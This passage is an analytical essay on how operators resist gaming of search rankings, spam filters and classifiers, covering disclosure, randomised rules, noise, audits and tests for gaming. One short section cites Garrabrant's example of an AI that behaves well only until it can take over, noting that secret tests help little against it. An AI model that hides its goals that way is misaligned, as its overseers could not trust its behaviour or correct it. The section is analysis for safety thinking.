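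Now suppose people think there is a 90% chance that the mark is 1.8 and a 10% chance that it is 2. Most of those who fake stop at 1.8, because faking another 0.2 to reach 2 would add only 0.1 to their chance of passing. Only people above 1.9 find it worth going to 2, so the operator makes no mistakes. The operator can truthfully say that the mark is either 1.8 or 2, but this works only because the statement leaves people's mistaken belief uncorrected. People who stopped at 1.8 will probably abandon that belief once they compare their rejections.

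Finding the best partial statement is NP-hard when people's beliefs can take any form, and operators seldom know what those beliefs are. A more practical approach is to consider what people will do with each piece of information. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a technology firm that tells job candidates to expect questions about lists and binary trees. Candidates who prepare for those questions will learn something useful. Similarly, a search engine can safely announce that it favours fast pages, because the obvious response is to make pages faster. It has much less reason to announce how many identical links make it suspect a link farm.

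### What a leak and published code revealed

In May 2024, internal documentation for Google's search systems became widely known after apparently being published by accident. It described about 14,000 attributes, including a measure of a site's authority and several measures of clicks. Google confirmed that the documents were genuine but warned against drawing conclusions from information that might be outdated, incomplete or out of context. The documents named possible signals but didn't give their weights or show which ones Google was using to rank pages.

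Some of this was already public, because a Google executive had testified in the 2023 antitrust trial about Navboost, a system that uses records of past clicks. The leak probably harmed Google's credibility more than its defences, because Google's staff had often played down clicks and site-wide authority in public. Someone who learns that clicks count can pay people to click on a result, but still doesn't know how many clicks it would take or how Google screens out false ones.

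X has deliberately revealed much more. In March 2023, when it was still called Twitter, it published much of its recommendation code but left out parts that it said could endanger users or help people manipulate the platform. Creators can see from the weights in its 2026 code which reactions to pursue. But they still can't calculate a post's score, because it depends on predictions about each viewer, based on histories that outsiders don't have.

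Publishing the code also helped accountability somewhat. In 2023 readers found labels that recorded whether a post's author was Elon Musk, a Democrat or a Republican. Twitter said it used the labels only for statistics, and removed them. The code alone couldn't prove Twitter's claim, since outsiders can't check that a company runs exactly what it publishes. Milli and colleagues got better evidence about what the feed favoured by comparing the tweets real users saw.

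### Duties to explain rankings

A 2019 EU regulation is meant to show businesses how rankings work without helping manipulators. It requires search engines to publish, in plain language, the main parameters that determine their rankings and the relative importance of each. They don't have to disclose their algorithms, or any information that would with reasonable certainty enable people to deceive or harm consumers by manipulating search results. "Reasonable certainty" is a fairly strict test, so a search engine can't withhold a main parameter just because somebody might abuse it.

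A description can satisfy such a duty and still be of little use. If a search engine says that relevance and quality matter most, a bakery owner learns almost nothing. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed repealing the regulation, saying that newer laws cover much of what it does. One of these, the Digital Services Act, requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems. It also lets regulators ask the largest platforms and search engines for more detail about how their systems work, so a regulator can examine a signal that would be risky to publish.

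### Sharing data with competitors

After ruling that Google had illegally monopolised search, a US federal judge ordered it in September 2025 to share some data about its index and its users' searches with qualified competitors. The index data includes spam scores, which Google has argued would help spammers if they leaked.

This worry is reasonable because spammers can learn more from a score than from a verdict. A score shows whether a change brought a page closer to passing, even when the page still fails. Competitors have little reason to give the scores to spammers, but each company that receives them adds to the risk of a leak. If ten companies each had a 2% chance of a leak in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 18%. However, Google also has a commercial reason to keep data from rivals, so its warnings alone are weak evidence of how much harm a leak would do.

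Both sides have appealed. In July 2026 the government and state enforcers asked the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding but reverse the judge's decision to let Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). In October Google asked the court to overturn the verdict, arguing that competition on the merits never breaks antitrust law (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). The two sides jointly asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

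They also disagree about how to carry out the existing order. Google has told the trial court that enforcers are demanding measures that go beyond that order, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*. In Europe, the Commission has similarly ordered Google to share search data with competitors under the Digital Markets Act. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*, quotes Google's objection that it would have to share private search histories "without sufficient anonymization". Hiding ranking signals from spammers wouldn't address that concern about users' privacy.

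### Accountability without a guide to gaming

People who want to hold an operator to account often need different information from people who want to game its system. A regulator may want to know whether a search engine favours its owner's products, and can judge this from results across many searches, while a link seller wants to know how much one more link would raise a page this week. Operators can therefore publish their goals, policies and error rates, and show auditors the weights in confidence, without making gaming much easier. Error rates would be especially useful, and spammers would learn very little from a reliable error rate for SpamBrain.

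The conflict is harder to avoid when someone appeals a decision. If Google tells a site owner only that the site has unnatural links, an innocent owner may not know which ones to remove. If Google lists every link it detected, a guilty owner learns which bought links it missed. A reviewer could examine the owner's evidence without handing over the list, but this takes staff time, and the owner has to trust the reviewer.

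Before relying on secrecy, an operator should ask what would happen if adversaries learned the signals tomorrow. If the ranking would still mostly work because the signals are hard to fake, secrecy is a useful extra. If the ranking would fail, secrecy only delays the failure, though the delay can still be valuable if the operator uses it to retrain the system or find a better signal.

### Secrecy against a superintelligent adversary

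How long secrecy works depends on the adversary's abilities. Garrabrant thinks it is unlikely to work against a superintelligent adversary and suggests it only for less capable ones. *Goodhart Taxonomy* doesn't argue the point in detail, but Lowd and Meek's experiment suggests one reason. Their simulated spammer needed thousands of tests partly because it knew so little about the filter at the start. A far more capable adversary might infer most of a proxy from the operator's goal and the data available for measuring it, and then need only a few observations to check its guess.

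Such an adversary could also choose when to reveal its own goal. Garrabrant's example is an AI that does what people want as long as it lacks the power to take over. Its good behaviour until then is the proxy, which people hope means it will always behave that way. Keeping the test details secret would help little if the AI could still tell that it lacked that power.

Garrabrant's only other suggestion is to choose a very simple proxy and optimise it so hard that adversaries have little control over which option wins. If the proxy is reaching Mars as fast as possible, for example, a plan with an adversary's additions might lose to a faster plan without them. Garrabrant stresses that this is not a good approach either, partly because the fastest rocket might accelerate too hard for its passengers to survive.

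## Deciding what to randomise

Operators can also keep adversaries uncertain by leaving part of a decision to chance. A secret rule protects an operator only until people work it out, but nobody can predict a coin toss, even if they know exactly how the operator will use the result. But randomising makes some decisions worse and leads operators to treat similar people differently. How serious these problems are depends heavily on what they randomise.

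| What the operator leaves to chance | Effect on an adversary | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| The rule that judges each item | A fake made for one rule may be wasted | Good items that only one of the rules accepts |
| The weights in a score | The return on each fake is uncertain | Honest creators, who can't tell what counts |
| The rank people see | It is harder to tell what a change achieved | Searchers, who get a worse order for a while |
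| Whom to audit | Any fake may get a close inspection | The operator, who pays for the checks |

### A draw between two rules

Suppose acceptance is worth 1 to an adversary, and the operator has two rules that use different features. Faking the features for either rule loses the adversary 0.6. If the operator always applies the same rule, the adversary fakes the features for that rule, is accepted and ends up 0.4 better off.

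The operator can instead toss a fair coin after each item arrives to choose which rule to apply, which researchers call a randomised classifier. Faking for one rule takes 0.6 and now works only half the time, so the expected gain is 0.5. Faking for both rules always works, but it takes 1.2 to gain 1. Both options lose more than they gain, so the adversary gives up, even though it knows both rules and the odds.

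The fair draw fails if faking takes less out of the adversary's gain. At 0.4 per rule, faking for one rule leaves a net gain of 0.1 and faking for both leaves 0.2, so the adversary fakes for both and always gets in. An uneven draw would still help a little. If the operator uses the first rule 61% of the time, faking for that rule alone leaves 0.21 and faking for both leaves 0.20, so the adversary fakes only for the first rule and gets in 61% of the time.

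Choosing at random among more rules would deter fakes that cost less to make. With ten equally likely rules, satisfying any one of them is worth only 0.1, so faking is deterred if it costs more than 0.1 per rule. But this only works if all ten rules judge quality well and a fake that satisfies one does nothing for the others, and few operators have ten rules like that.

An operator could get some of this protection without randomising by requiring every item to pass both rules. An adversary who fails both would again have to pay 1.2 to be accepted. But one who already passes the first rule could pay 0.6 for certain acceptance. Under the fair draw, the same 0.6 would only raise the chance of acceptance from a half to one, so it wouldn't be worth paying. Requiring both rules also rejects every good item that fails just one, while the draw rejects half of those items.

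Randomising the weights in a ranking is often less effective. In the earlier example of a published formula, a feature had a weight of 2 and agents faked half a unit of it. If the operator instead picks a weight of 1 or 3 with equal odds, the average return is still 2, so agents who care only about the average still fake half a unit. Manheim says that uncertain weights make gaming harder and, on average, less rewarding, though people will see the metric as less fair. The claim about gaming seems right for agents who dislike risk or must reach a threshold to get anything, but not for every score that rewards each extra point.

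### When a mixture beats every fixed rule

In *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, Jack Geary and Henry Gouk ask when a random draw can beat the best fixed rule. The best draw can never do worse, because an operator is free to put all the probability on the best fixed rule. In the first version, from February 2025, they present a theorem that the best draw makes strictly fewer errors if two conditions hold:

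- Even the best fixed rule makes some errors once people have responded to it.
- At least two fixed rules tie for best, and no way of responding is a best response to both.

The proof takes a fair draw between two tied rules, f and f′. When people respond to either rule on its own, it has an error rate of R*. When they respond to the draw, its error rate is an average:

error of the draw = ½ × (error of f + error of f′), both measured under people's response to the draw

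By the second condition, this response can be a best response to at most one of the rules. If it is a best response to f, then f has an error rate of R*. According to the proof, f′ then has an error rate below R*, because people are not responding to f′ in the way that suits them best. The average is therefore below R*. If the response is a best response to neither rule, both error rates are below R*, and so is their average.

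The step about f′ treats people's best response as the operator's worst case. That is reasonable for a spammer who can satisfy only one rule, because anything that makes spam less likely to get through also reduces the operator's errors. But qualified people also change their features, and when they respond less well, the operator wrongly rejects them.

The theorem is false as stated. Suppose 100 applicants look identical and 90 of them are qualified. Rule f accepts anyone with certificate A, and rule f′ accepts anyone with certificate B. Each certificate costs 0.6 and has nothing to do with quality. Under either rule, all 100 applicants buy the certificate and the operator makes 10 errors. Both of the theorem's conditions hold. If the operator instead chooses between the rules by a fair draw, nobody will pay 0.6 for a half chance of acceptance, so the operator rejects everyone and makes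 90 errors. No other odds bring the errors below 10, because identical applicants all have the same chance of acceptance.

The step can fail even when only spammers adapt. In the example with costs of 0.4, faking for both rules is not a best response to either rule alone, but both rules accept the result. A fair draw between the rules then makes as many errors as a fixed rule.

The rewritten version of the paper replaces the theorem with a condition that is both necessary and sufficient for a fair draw between two rules:

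Λ = error of f + error of f′ − 2 × error of the draw

Here each rule's error is measured when people respond to that rule alone. The draw beats every fixed rule exactly when Λ exceeds the total amount by which f and f′ fall short of the best fixed rule. This condition is little more than arithmetic, but the paper also splits Λ among groups of people whose behaviour the draw changes. Each group contributes its share of unqualified people minus its share of qualified people, so the draw helps only where it mostly affects the unqualified. For people who would game either rule alone but give up under the draw, the difference counts twice. In the certificate example, their contribution is 2 × (0.1 − 0.9) = −1.6.

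Choosing between two rules at random reduces gaming in three ways. Some people fake what one rule requires and get in only half the time (*dilution*). Some stop faking (*deterrence*). Others already satisfy one rule and don't make the effort to satisfy the second (*settling*).

The paper's first example is weak because a mixture reduces the error rate from 0.61 to 0.50, but half the people in the example are qualified, so accepting everybody would also give 0.50. In a second artificial example, the rate falls from 0.43 to 0.34, a real gain. Geary and Gouk also tested mixtures of decision trees on three datasets. Choosing between two trees with equal probability beat the best single tree when faking was neither very easy nor very hard, and adding more trees helped little.

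Keeping a single tree secret could work even better than randomising, but only until people pooled a few observations. Randomising kept its advantage even after they did.

### Letting the chance of acceptance rise gradually

A pass mark invites gaming because a tiny increase in score can turn certain rejection into certain acceptance. An operator can remove this jump by making the chance of acceptance rise slowly with the score. In an example from *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020), half the population is unqualified and has a score of 1, and the other half is qualified and has a score of 2. Acceptance is worth 1 to each person, and moving from a score of 1 to 2 takes effort worth 0.5. Any fixed rule is right only half the time, because if it accepts a score of 2, everyone with a 1 moves up to 2. But if the operator always accepts a 2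 and accepts a 1 half the time, moving up gains only 0.5, which is no more than the effort it takes, so nobody does it. The operator is then right 75% of the time.

Braverman and Garg measure a rule's *efficiency*, which is its accuracy minus what qualified people spend on gaming. They prove that, under fairly mild assumptions about costs, some rule with the highest possible efficiency gives nobody a reason to game. It meets this condition for any two scores:

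chance of acceptance at x′ − chance of acceptance at x ≤ cost of moving from x to x′

In the earlier pass-mark example, the operator wanted entrants of quality 7 or more and each faked point cost 0.5, so the chance of acceptance can rise by at most 0.5 per point, for instance from zero at 6 to certainty at 8. The table compares this with two public marks, and with a noisy measurement:

| Rule | Wrong decisions | Spending by qualified entrants, averaged over all entrants | Efficiency |
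|---|---|---|---|
| Public mark of 7 | 20% | 0 | 0.80 |
| Public mark of 9 | 0% | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Chance rising from 6 to 8 | 5% | 0 | 0.95 |
| Mark of 7, with noise of 0.8 points | 6% | 0 | 0.94 |

The random rule is the most efficient of these but not the most accurate. An operator who cared only about accuracy would publish a mark of 9, even though good entrants would then have to pay for the faking. Braverman and Garg note that their result can fail if qualified people's spending is given less weight than accuracy.

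The rule also has to suit the people who can fake most easily. If some can do so at 0.25 per point, the chance of acceptance can rise by only 0.25 per point, from zero at a score of 5 to certainty at 9, and wrong decisions double to 10%. Even at the steeper slope, an entrant of quality 7.5 has a 25% chance of rejection, so they may be turned down while somebody identical gets in. This matters much more for a loan than for one post among hundreds. Braverman and Garg point out that the law may require the same outcome for applicants with the same features.

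The operator will also be tempted to abandon the random rule it promised to use. If the rule works, nobody fakes, so the operator sees everyone's true score and could avoid all mistakes by accepting exactly those who score 7 or more. Once people expect this, they start faking again. Braverman and Garg prove that, under the same assumptions about costs, any random rule more accurate than every fixed rule creates this temptation. The operator therefore needs a way to commit itself to the rule, such as an outside auditor who checks the draws.

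Commitment is even harder when several operators judge the same people. Each operator has less reason to keep its promise for the good of the market, and people get several chances. Someone with a 50% chance at each of three platforms that decide independently has an 87.5% chance of getting into at least one.

### Making the measurement noisy

Noise in the measurement can have much the same effect without a promise. Suppose the operator applies a fixed mark of 7 but sees each entrant's quality only with a random error. Faking a point then raises the chance of passing but doesn't guarantee it. If the errors are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the chance rises fastest at the mark, by 1/(σ√(2π)) per point. To keep this rate at or below 0.5, σ must be at least 0.8, as in the last row of the table. The operator can't go back on this arrangement, because it never sees the true scores.

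Braverman and Garg show that noise can also make a rule fairer. They consider two groups with the same qualifications but different costs of faking, and an operator who sets a single pass mark to maximise overall accuracy. In their example, decisions are less accurate for the smaller group whether its costs are higher or lower, because the pass mark suits the majority. Adding enough noise to stop both groups faking makes decisions equally accurate for both, since the difference in costs no longer matters. In some cases overall accuracy rises too.

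These results come from constructed examples with a single feature. Braverman and Garg suggest adding noise by restricting the information the decision-maker gets. A search engine might do this by judging a large site from a random sample of its pages. But the noise has to stay the same when people try again, because someone who can resubmit the same work until the error is favourable has a much better chance than someone who submits it once.

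### Whether to announce the draw

So far the operator has drawn the rule after people have responded. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (Ahmadi, Blum and Yang, 2023) shows that announcing the drawn rule before they respond can work much better. In its setting, the operator judges people one at a time, seeing only their altered features, and learns afterwards whether each was qualified. People may arrive in the worst possible order. The operator wants to make only a few more mistakes than the best fixed rule would have made on the same people.

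Suppose ten positions surround a centre. People at the centre can move freely to any of the ten, and people at those positions can move freely to the centre. There are ten rules, each of which accepts only one of the outer positions. If the operator hides which rule it has drawn, it will always misjudge somebody at least half the time. If some position offers at least an even chance of acceptance, the operator will misjudge an unqualified person who starts there or next to it. If no position does, it will misjudge a qualified person at the centre, who has less than an even chance wherever they go. Each of these people would be misjudged by at most one of the ten fixed rules. After 1,000 such arrivals, the operator has made at least 500 mistakes on average, and the best fixed rule has made at most 100.

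If the operator announces each draw, the qualified person at the centre can see where to go. A fair draw among the ten rules then misjudges each of these people at most a tenth of the time. More generally, the operator's expected mistakes are a simple average of the mistakes each rule would make on its own, so the operator can gradually shift probability towards the better rules. It can't do this with a hidden draw, even when nobody has a reason to game the rules. Ahmadi and colleagues show that a rule of the kind Braverman and Garg recommend can still be wrong about a quarter of the time when people arrive in the worst order.

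This seems to conflict with the first example, where hiding the draw deterred the adversary. The difference is again the qualified people who need to move. Hiding the draw discourages fakers but leaves these people guessing. So hiding the draw, like hiding the rule, makes more sense for spam filters than for lenders.

Announced draws also let the operator learn faster. Occasionally it can announce that it will accept everyone. Nobody then has a reason to change anything, so it sees true features and can work out how every rule would have done. Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026), in *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification*, add that a rejected person's features are also genuine, since people in the model move only when it gets them accepted. By learning from both, they reduce the number of extra mistakes to the order of

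√(T × ln n)

for T people and n rules, which is as good as in a world without gaming. With a million people and 1,000 rules, this is about 2,600, compared with about 67,000 under the formula for Ahmadi and colleagues' method, ignoring constant factors in both.

Randomisation doesn't always improve learning. If one of the 1,000 rules never makes a mistake, an operator can use each rule until it makes a mistake, then switch to another, and will make at most 999 mistakes however many people arrive. Hutton and colleagues prove that in the worst case a random method can't do substantially better in the long run. By their formulas, again ignoring constants, randomising helps only for roughly the first 145,000 people.

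The method would be hard to use for email. In the million-person example, the operator accepts everyone about once in 380 decisions, and an email provider that did this would knowingly deliver phishing messages. The model also assumes that the operator knows every change people could make and always finds out who was qualified.

### Half and half, or no mixing at all

Vorobeychik and Li, who showed that an observer can copy a fixed filter, also worked out the best way to mix two. Let the worse filter have an error rate of e₁, the better one e₂, and let them disagree on a share D of mail. The provider uses the worse filter with probability p. An adversary who watches many decisions and fits the best single rule to them will still be wrong on some mail:

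error in the adversary's copy = D × min(p, 1 − p)

provider's own error = p × e₁ + (1 − p) × e₂

The provider gives a weight of β to making the copy inaccurate and 1 − β to its own accuracy. As p rises from zero to a half, each step adds the same amount to both errors. It is therefore worth going all the way to a half or not starting at all, except in the case of an exact tie. Beyond a half, both errors change in the wrong direction for the provider. Mixing pays when

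β × D > (1 − β) × (e₁ − e₂)

If two classifiers have error rates of 7% and 4% and disagree on 10% of mail, mixing them is worthwhile once β exceeds about 0.23. Mixing raises the provider's own error from 4% to 5.5% and leaves the adversary's copy wrong on 5% of mail.

Mixing filters helps less as they become more accurate. Two filters can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so D can't exceed the sum of their error rates. If further training lowers the rates to 5% and 2%, the filters disagree on at most 7% of mail, and β has to exceed a threshold of at least 0.30. Vorobeychik and Li found the same pattern in a test on Enron emails. They split the features into two sets, trained a filter on each and chose between the filters at random with equal odds. Copies of the mixture were less accurate than copies of a single filter, but the mixture's advantage faded as they trained the two filters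 on more mail and the filters came to agree.

An inaccurate copy helps the provider only if it makes attacks fail, so Vorobeychik and Li also modelled attacks directly. If an adversary tailors one message to get past one filter, the provider should always choose between the two filters with equal probability. If the attack affects a broad class of messages indiscriminately, the provider should usually use the better filter. They consider ordinary spam closer to the indiscriminate kind of attack and spear phishing closer to the targeted kind.

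Even against tailored messages, the gain in their model is small. If the filters disagree on 10% of mail, a message that gets past one has a 90% chance of also getting past the other, so a half-and-half mixture lets through 95% of tailored messages instead of all of them. This assumes the filters disagree about tailored messages only as often as about ordinary mail. A message full of words chosen to fool one filter could easily fail another that looks at the sender, so the real gain may be larger.

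Repeated attempts weaken a mixture in two ways. First, adversaries can learn it by averaging their results. A message that beats only one of two equally likely filters has about a 3% chance of getting through five times in a row, so a spammer can identify messages that beat both by testing each one five times. The mixture slows this testing but doesn't prevent it. Second, a spammer can send the same message again. If the message beats only one of the filters, sending two copies gives a 75% chance that at least one arrives.

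A provider can stop the second tactic by drawing a filter once for each sender and keeping it for some time. But if only one filter accepts an honest newsletter, either all of its issues or none of them will arrive until the next draw. Drawing again for each message spreads the harm more evenly but gives spammers more chances.

### Delaying and scrambling changes in rank

Search engines can instead randomise what site owners see after a change. Google described a way to do this in a patent application first filed in June 2005. Normally, if a spammer's new links raise a page's score, its rank rises as soon as the search engine recalculates it, and the spammer learns that the links worked. With Google's method, the page passes through temporary ranks before reaching its new one. It may climb slowly for about 70 days, or fall for about 20 days before rising. The search engine can choose the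 pattern at random, for a single page or for everything on a site or server.

The confusion is also meant to expose manipulators. For example, new links might be due to raise a page's score from 0.60 to 0.66. If the score falls at first, a spammer may remove the links, and if it rises too slowly, the spammer may add more. The search engine watches for these reactions and can provoke more by adding larger swings or random noise to a suspicious page's score. In the claims of *Ranking documents*, the earlier of two related patents, the search engine lowers the page's score only when the signal of spam passes a threshold.

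Honest owners also react when their rank falls. Suppose 1% of 10,000 sites are manipulating their rank, and 80% of manipulators and 10% of honest owners undo a change after a fall. A single test flags 80 manipulators and 990 honest sites. If the search engine requires the same reaction three times in a row, and each reaction is independent of the last, it flags about 51 manipulators and 10 honest sites. But an anxious owner who reacts once will probably react again, so the test would flag more honest sites than this. The patent relies on correlations over successive attempts but gives no error rates.

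Noise also puts honest owners at a disadvantage, because they have fewer chances to average it out. If random swings have a standard deviation of ten places, a bakery with one site can hardly tell whether a faster page helped. A link seller who makes the same change to 100 similar sites, each with its own random swing, can average the results and cut the uncertainty to one place. Giving all of an owner's sites the same pattern would prevent this, but only if the search engine can tell who owns them. Searchers also lose, because a page that has truly improved may take ten weeks to reach its proper place.

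The US patent office approved *Ranking documents* in 2012 and an updated patent in 2014, according to Search Engine Journal, whose columnist reports experiencing the effects. But a patent doesn't prove that Google ever used the method, and a site owner can't easily tell a deliberate delay from ordinary movement in search results.

### Promoting new pages at random

Randomising ranks can also help good pages that nobody has found yet. A search engine that ranks pages by popularity puts new pages near the bottom, where few people see them, so even excellent ones take a long time to become popular. *Shuffling a Stacked Deck* (Pandey, Roy and colleagues, 2005) addresses this discovery problem and does not model adversaries.

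Their remedy is to put pages that no monitored user has visited into a separate pool. The search engine fills each place in the results from this pool with a probability of 10%, and otherwise with the next page in the normal ranking. It can leave the top result alone, since people often search for one particular site. In simulations this usually improved the average quality of the pages people visited, although established pages lost some visits.

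Pandey and colleagues also tried a simpler version on a website of jokes and quotations, with 962 volunteers over 45 days. One group saw items ranked by popularity, and the other saw the same kind of ranking with unseen items inserted in random order from position 21 onwards. In the last 15 days, the share of votes that were "funny" was about 60% higher in the second group. This is encouraging for discovery, but jokes are quick to judge and their authors had nothing to gain from the votes.

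On the open web, the pool of pages eligible for random promotion would attract spam. If it held 1,000 honest new pages and a spammer added 9,000 generated ones, the spammer would get nine in ten of the promoted places on average. An operator could limit how many pages each owner can enter, or admit only pages that pass a basic spam check. Random promotion would then let new sites be seen without buying links, which might remove one reason honest owners have to game the rankings.

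### Auditing at random

An operator can also keep its rule fixed and randomise whom it audits, for instance by having someone read a site's pages and trace its links. In the first example, gaming a fixed rule cost 0.6 and brought acceptance worth 1. Suppose an audit always detects the fake, cancels the acceptance and imposes a further penalty of 3. The adversary's expected gain is then

1 − 0.6 − (audit rate) × (1 + 3)

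This falls below zero once the operator audits more than 10% of accepted items. Without the extra penalty, the operator would have to audit more than 40%.

Repeated attempts now work against the adversary. With a 10% audit rate, someone who submits 20 fakes has an 88% chance of having at least one audited. If the operator then removes all 20, mass production becomes much riskier. But the operator has to know that the 20 items belong together, and the penalty has to matter. Losing an account matters little to a spammer who can replace it for a few cents.

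Random audits are also easier to justify to honest people than random rules. An audit takes up their time, but it changes their outcome only if the auditor makes a mistake. If auditors wrongly condemn 2% of the honest items they check, an audit rate of 10% harms two in every thousand honest items. Larger penalties make a good appeals process more important. Penalties also bring back the risk that rivals will plant evidence, so auditors have to establish who was responsible for a fake.

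Operators will usually want to audit suspicious items more often, but they shouldn't leave any group with no chance of an audit. If a search engine checks only sites with a spam mass above 80%, link farms will aim for 79%. It is better to use most audits on suspicious items and a fixed share on items drawn at random from everything else.

The operator also has to keep auditing even when it finds little. If a 10% rate deters nearly everyone, most audits will turn up nothing, and a manager may reasonably ask why the company pays for them. The same temptation arises with Braverman and Garg's random rule. But if the manager cuts the rate to 5%, the expected gain from faking rises from zero to 0.2.

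## Checking for gaming and revising the metric

Audits can catch individual fakes, but they don't show whether the metric as a whole still tracks the goal. Operators need several tests to check that, because any one test can raise a false alarm or miss a problem. The testing starts before anyone has had a chance to game the metric.

### Imagining the gaming before launch

Manheim recommends *pre-gaming*, in which designers imagine how people will exploit a proposed metric and then change it, or the conditions on the reward, to prevent this. Suppose a recipe search engine plans to rank pages by how long readers stay on them. A site owner could keep readers longer without improving the recipe by putting a long life story above the ingredients. Designers who foresee this could count only the time after a reader reaches the ingredients. Before launch, they should also start recording how many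 words come before the ingredients, because afterward it may be too late to find out what pages used to look like.

Manheim warns against going on to prescribe exact methods. A school that pays teachers by classroom hours discourages them from preparing lessons, but if it responds by requiring specific kinds of preparation, teachers can't choose what suits their class. Similarly, a 300-word limit on recipes would remove the life stories but leave too little room to explain puff pastry properly.

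### A measure that the ranking never uses

The operator also needs a measure of the goal that plays no part in the ranking. The recipe search engine could pay people to grade a random sample of pages without seeing the pages' scores. If the grades fed into the ranking, site owners would have a reason to game them too. If engineers try fifty changes to the ranking and keep the one with the best grades, they partly select for luck, so the operator should hold back a second sample that nobody uses to choose between changes. The grades are still a proxy, since graders may like an attractive page whose recipe doesn't work, but site owners gain nothing by exploiting that weakness.

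An operator can then track the correlation between scores and grades among the top-scoring pages. Manheim points out that this correlation is weaker at high scores even without gaming. If scores and grades follow a normal distribution with a correlation of 0.7 over all pages, the correlation is 0.37 within the top tenth by score and 0.29 within the top hundredth. The right baseline is therefore the correlation in the same part of the ranking before the metric counted.

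Suppose graders assess 400 pages for each figure in this table:

| Pages in the top tenth by score | Correlation before launch | Correlation a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Sites that earn money from visitors | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| Sites that don't, such as libraries | 0.36 | 0.34 |

To allow for chance, the operator converts each correlation *r* to ½ ln((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)), which has a standard error of about 1/√(400 − 3). On this scale the correlation fell by 0.29 for the commercial sites and 0.02 for the others. The falls differ by 0.27, with a standard error of √(4/397), or 0.10, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A change in the graders' standards is also unlikely, because it should have affected both groups. Gaming is the obvious explanation, but a wave of new commercial sites that the metric happens to score inaccurately would have the same effect.

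The operator should also track the average grade of the top pages. In the benign case that Majka and El-Mhamdi describe, the correlation between the metric and quality fades among the top results, but their quality keeps rising, so repairing the metric is much less urgent.

### Bunching, and comparisons around a change

People who game a score with a threshold will often do just enough to reach it. Suppose the recipe search engine starts giving a badge to pages that score 70 or more. Before the badge, 370 pages scored exactly 70. Three months later, 610 do, and the number scoring 67 to 69 has fallen by about 240. Site owners have probably raised those pages' scores just enough to get the badge.

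The counts can't show whether they did this by faking, because some owners may have corrected a real fault, such as a missing oven temperature. Average grades can't show this either, because a page that faked its way from 68 to 70 is almost as good as an honest 70. A better test is to show graders the old and new versions of each page that crossed the mark, in random order. If they prefer the new version only half the time, the changes that earned the extra points didn't help readers. Bunching also mostly reveals small fakes, since a page that fakes its way from 40 to 85 doesn't add to the number of pages at 70.

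The lack of a sharp spike at the threshold is weak evidence that nobody is gaming the metric. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, point out that perfectly rational and informed people would produce sudden jumps in behaviour that researchers often don't observe. Real site owners misjudge the threshold, add a safety margin or never get round to changing anything, so gaming may appear as a low hump above it.

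Changing the metric is another test, because behaviour that served only the old metric should fade. If life stories shrink after the search engine stops counting reading time, owners were probably writing them for the ranking. Other things change in the same months, including fashions in recipe writing, so the operator can change the metric for a random half of its topics first. Manheim notes that giving different groups different weights is useful for comparing metrics. Comparing the two halves will understate the effect if owners with pages in both rewrite all of them, or if owners don't notice the change before the test ends.

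### A year of product-review searches

Outsiders can record a search engine's results even though they can't see its scores. For *Is Google Getting Worse?* (2024), Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues recorded the top 20 results for 7,392 queries, such as "best headphones" and "best anvils", on Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage (which passes on Google's results). They collected results in August 2022 and about every two weeks from late October 2022 to September 2023. Many product reviews earn commission through affiliate links, so the reviewer's interest in a sale can conflict with the reader's interest in honest advice.

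For comparison, the researchers ran the same queries on ChatNoir, a research search engine. It matches the words in a query against ClueWeb22, a fixed collection of 200 million popular web pages.

| Source | Pages with affiliate links | Spam sites among its most frequent sites |
|---|---|---|
| Startpage (Google) | 29% | 9% |
| Bing | 42% | 23% |
| DuckDuckGo | 41% | 31% |
| ChatNoir | 18% | 3% |
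| All of ClueWeb22 | 2.35% | not classified |

(The paper's abstract says that the majority of search results use affiliate marketing, which doesn't match these figures.)

Site owners have no reason to optimise for ChatNoir, so the gap between it and the commercial engines could be a sign of gaming. But Bevendorff and colleagues note that the gap could also arise because ChatNoir is worse at finding reviews or has fewer of them in its collection. Reviews made up 39% of its results, against 54% of Startpage's.

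Pages near the top of the commercial results had more affiliate links on average, and their text was longer and more repetitive. Some correlations with rank reach 0.99, but they use the average of all pages at each rank, which removes nearly all the variation between individual pages. None of the features could predict where a given page would rank. Length alone also makes a text repeat more words, so repetition is an uncertain sign of bad writing.

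Google made eleven substantial ranking updates during the study. After the August and September 2022 updates, several spam sites disappeared, and the number of affiliate links on the most link-heavy pages fell sharply. Between updates, affiliate pages slowly regained their rankings. Bevendorff and colleagues concluded that the advantage most likely alternated between search engines and spammers, rather than either side steadily winning.

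Despite its title, the study doesn't show that Google was getting worse. Google's results had somewhat less affiliate spam at the end than at the start, and between February and August 2023 Bing cut the link count of its most link-heavy pages by almost 70%. Text did become more repetitive on every engine, which may mean that quality fell. But a single year of data can't show whether search was better five years earlier. Product reviews are also an unusually commercial kind of search, so the results are little evidence about searches for a poem or a bus timetable. The study collected no reports from searchers on whether the pages had helped them.

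Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) also examined YouTube reviews of several thousand products and judged at least a third of the reviews to be spam or low quality.

Nobody seems to have repeated the web measurements since. The closest later evidence is *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025), which studied searches that can lead to unreliable sites. The study found that three core updates and two spam updates had no large effect on the average quality of the sites Google returned, although the averages may hide changes for some queries.

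Anyone who extends such measurements to AI answers also has to decide what counts as a citation. *User First Intelligence* (2026), whose author owns an analytics platform, reports that two definitions of a citation in AI Overviews gave results that differed almost threefold at one point and by about a third at another.

### Competitions to write the top result

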